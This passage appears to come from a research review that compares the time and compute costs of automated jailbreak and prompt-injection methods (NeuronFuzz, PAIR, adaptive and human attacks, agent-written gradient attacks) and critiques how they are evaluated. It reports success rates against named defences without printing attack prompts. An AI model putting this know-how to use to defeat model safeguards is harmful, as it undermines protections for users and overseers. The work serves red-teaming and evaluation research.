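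A budget in seconds leaves out other resources. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, PAIR ran a second large model to write its prompts, and LLM-Fuzzer used a commercial one. The times include the wait for these models but not the extra memory or the fees.

### The cost of a jailbreak on GPT-OSS-20B

On GPT-OSS-20B, NeuronFuzz took 72.5 seconds per successful search and found jailbreaks for 96 of 100 requests, while PAIR took 44.7 seconds and found them for 43. These times leave out failed searches and setup. NeuronFuzz's setup for this model took 21 minutes 10 seconds, which adds 13.2 seconds to each of its 96 successes.

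The total search time depends on how long failed searches take. NeuronFuzz tests a response only at the end of its search, so its failures should take about as long as its successes. PAIR stops early when it succeeds, so its failures should take longer. The table's low estimate for PAIR assumes that failed and successful searches take equally long. The high estimate assumes that search time is proportional to the number of responses. PAIR's successes took 18.6 responses on average and its failures could use up to 90, so a failed search that used all 90 would take about 216 seconds.

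| | NeuronFuzz | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Time per successful search | 72.5 s | 44.7 s |
| Failed searches per discovery | 0.04 | 1.33 |
| Setup per discovery | 13.2 s | none |
| Estimated full cost per discovery | 89 s | 104–331 s |

Counting everything reverses the ranking, although the difference is small under the low estimate. NeuronFuzz makes up for its setup after about 6 requests under the high estimate and 47 under the low one. PAIR is faster for a tester who only wants to know whether the model can be jailbroken, because it should find a first jailbreak in two to six minutes, before NeuronFuzz finishes its setup.

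### Repeated sampling

The simplest alternative is to try existing jailbreaks until one works. In Xu and colleagues' tests on GPT-OSS-20B, handwritten templates succeeded on 14 of 4,000 prompts, or about one in 286. LLM-Fuzzer took about 0.44 seconds per response in their main experiment, including the time to write each prompt. At that speed, 286 attempts would take about 126 seconds, not much longer than the 89 seconds for NeuronFuzz.

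This estimate is rough because the two experiments used different requests and the successes may be concentrated on a few easy ones. LLM-Fuzzer's results suggest they are, since it found jailbreaks for only 48 of 100 requests despite running for up to 500 rounds on each. Repeated sampling may therefore find some jailbreaks quickly but be poorly suited to finding one for every request. A direct comparison would give repeated sampling the same total time as NeuronFuzz, including setup.

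### Adaptive and human attacks

More sophisticated attacks can also succeed without interpretability. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. A prompt injection is text planted in material that a model reads, such as an email, to divert it from the user's task. The original evaluations of most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

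The study used four kinds of attack: gradient search, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write attacks, an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts, and a human competition. It used gradient search against only one defence, where the gradient method GCG succeeded 96% of the time and reinforcement learning 98%. Reinforcement learning also succeeded on every request against Circuit Breakers, a defence that retrains a model's internal representations. That attack used the model's output probabilities and a judge's score, but not the model's activations.

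The human competition had more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that people and the evolutionary search both attempted, while the search succeeded on 69% within 800 queries. But this compares many people with a single run of the search. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search. Nasr and colleagues also caution that an attempt by a person and an automated query have very different costs.

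Their query counts leave out failed searches, as Xu and colleagues' times do. For GPT-5 Mini protected by a filter called PIGuard, the search succeeded on 49% of scenarios, with a median of 82 queries per success. Each failed search used 800 queries. If we treat the median as an average and include the failures, the search used about 900 queries per success.

The study shows that attackers often don't need to understand a model's internals to break its defences. It did not test an attack based on interpretability, so it does not show that such knowledge is useless. The researchers also deliberately placed few limits on computing resources, so their success rates are weak evidence about how efficient the attacks are.

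### Attack algorithms written by AI agents

Panfilov and colleagues had AI agents improve the search algorithm itself. An agent receives code and results for 33 existing attacks, writes a new algorithm, tests it with a fixed amount of computation and uses the results to plan the next version. The algorithms use the target model's gradients, but the agents do not receive probes or refusal directions.

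One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. On 40 harmful requests that the agent had not used in development, the best new algorithms from two independent runs succeeded on 75% and 80%, compared with 48% for the best existing attack. The other main target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injections. An algorithm developed on three unrelated models succeeded on all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best existing method after automatic tuning. An earlier abstract reported 56% for the best baseline, so the reported advantage has shrunk from 44 percentage points to 18.

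These comparisons leave out what it took to develop the algorithms. In the run that produced the algorithm for Meta-SecAlign, the agent ran 100 experiments with five targets each. If each experiment used its full budget, development took as much computation as 50 attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model, not counting the computation used by the agent itself. Development also depended on earlier human work. With access to all the existing attacks, Claude Opus 4.6 got the loss on the development task down to 0.12, but only to 2.12 when it started with GCG alone and had to find anything else online.

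Nasr and colleagues attacked the same 70-billion-parameter model without gradients. Their evolutionary search succeeded on 96% of scenarios, with a median of 37 queries per success. Even at 10,000 tokens per query, 37 queries would need about a twentieth of the computation that *Claudini* allows for one attack, not counting the model that rewrote the prompts. But the tasks differed, because the evolutionary search used readable text to make an agent take a harmful action, while *Claudini*'s algorithms had to force a particular word using 20 tokens.

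*Claudini* also provides a rare check on whether internal terms still help after tuning. Its development task is to make a model output a random sequence of tokens. The table gives the average loss over five models, where lower is better:

| Method | Default settings | After automatic tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 4.43 | 3.26 |
| GCG with a term for attention to the attack text | 3.76 | 3.68 |
| I-GCG, a later variant | 3.43 | 2.51 |
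| I-GCG with a term for intermediate activations | 4.92 | not given |
| Best algorithm written by an agent | 1.85 | not applicable |

The attention term improved GCG with default settings, but plain GCG did better after tuning. The activation term made I-GCG worse, and a similar term raised the loss in one of the agent's own algorithms. This task involves no refusal, so it does not test methods that target the refusal direction. It still shows that tuning the baseline can remove an apparent benefit of internal guidance. The same could happen in studies that compare a new internal target with standard GCG.

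### Standards from fuzzing research

Fuzzing researchers have faced similar problems. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) examined 32 papers, found problems in every evaluation, and showed through experiments that such problems can lead to wrong conclusions. According to *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021), the 2018 paper recommends 30 trials of 24 hours each, a test of statistical significance, and a measure of effect size, which is the probability that a random run of one fuzzer beats a random run of another. It also recommends testing on programs with known bugs, because automatic methods for grouping crashes often miscount the underlying faults. *SoK* (2024) repeats the advice to run enough trials and count bugs.

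The main attack studies meet these standards only in part:

| Study | Repeated searches | Budget | Unit of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues (NeuronFuzz) | One per request | Different limits for each method | Request |
| Collu and colleagues (Mechanistic AutoDAN) | One per request | Same population size and iteration limit | Request |
| Panfilov and colleagues (*Claudini*) | Two development runs on one target | Same arithmetic per attack | Request or target text |
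| Nasr and colleagues | One automated search per scenario | 800 queries for the search, no common limit for people | Scenario |

Testing 100 requests partly makes up for the lack of repeated trials. NeuronFuzz found jailbreaks for 96 of them and LLM-Fuzzer for 48, a gap that can't be explained by which requests happened to be chosen. But all 100 NeuronFuzz searches on a model used the same alarm score, so an unusually good or bad score would affect every result. Repeating the whole procedure, including setup, would show how much the discovery rate varies. In *Claudini*, two development runs produced very different algorithms with similar success rates, which is some evidence that the improvement does not depend on one lucky run.

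None of these studies counts distinct weaknesses. A discovery rate counts each request once, but the same weakness may explain many discoveries. When Xu and colleagues optimised templates for 100 requests together, the five templates with the lowest alarm scores were enough to jailbreak at least 90% of requests on four models, including GPT-OSS-20B, and 82% on a fifth model.

This could change the time comparison again. If NeuronFuzz's 96 discoveries on GPT-OSS-20B came from only five weaknesses, it would have taken about 28 minutes per weakness, including setup and failures. If PAIR's 43 discoveries came from nine or more weaknesses, PAIR would have taken less time per weakness, even under the high estimate for its failed searches.
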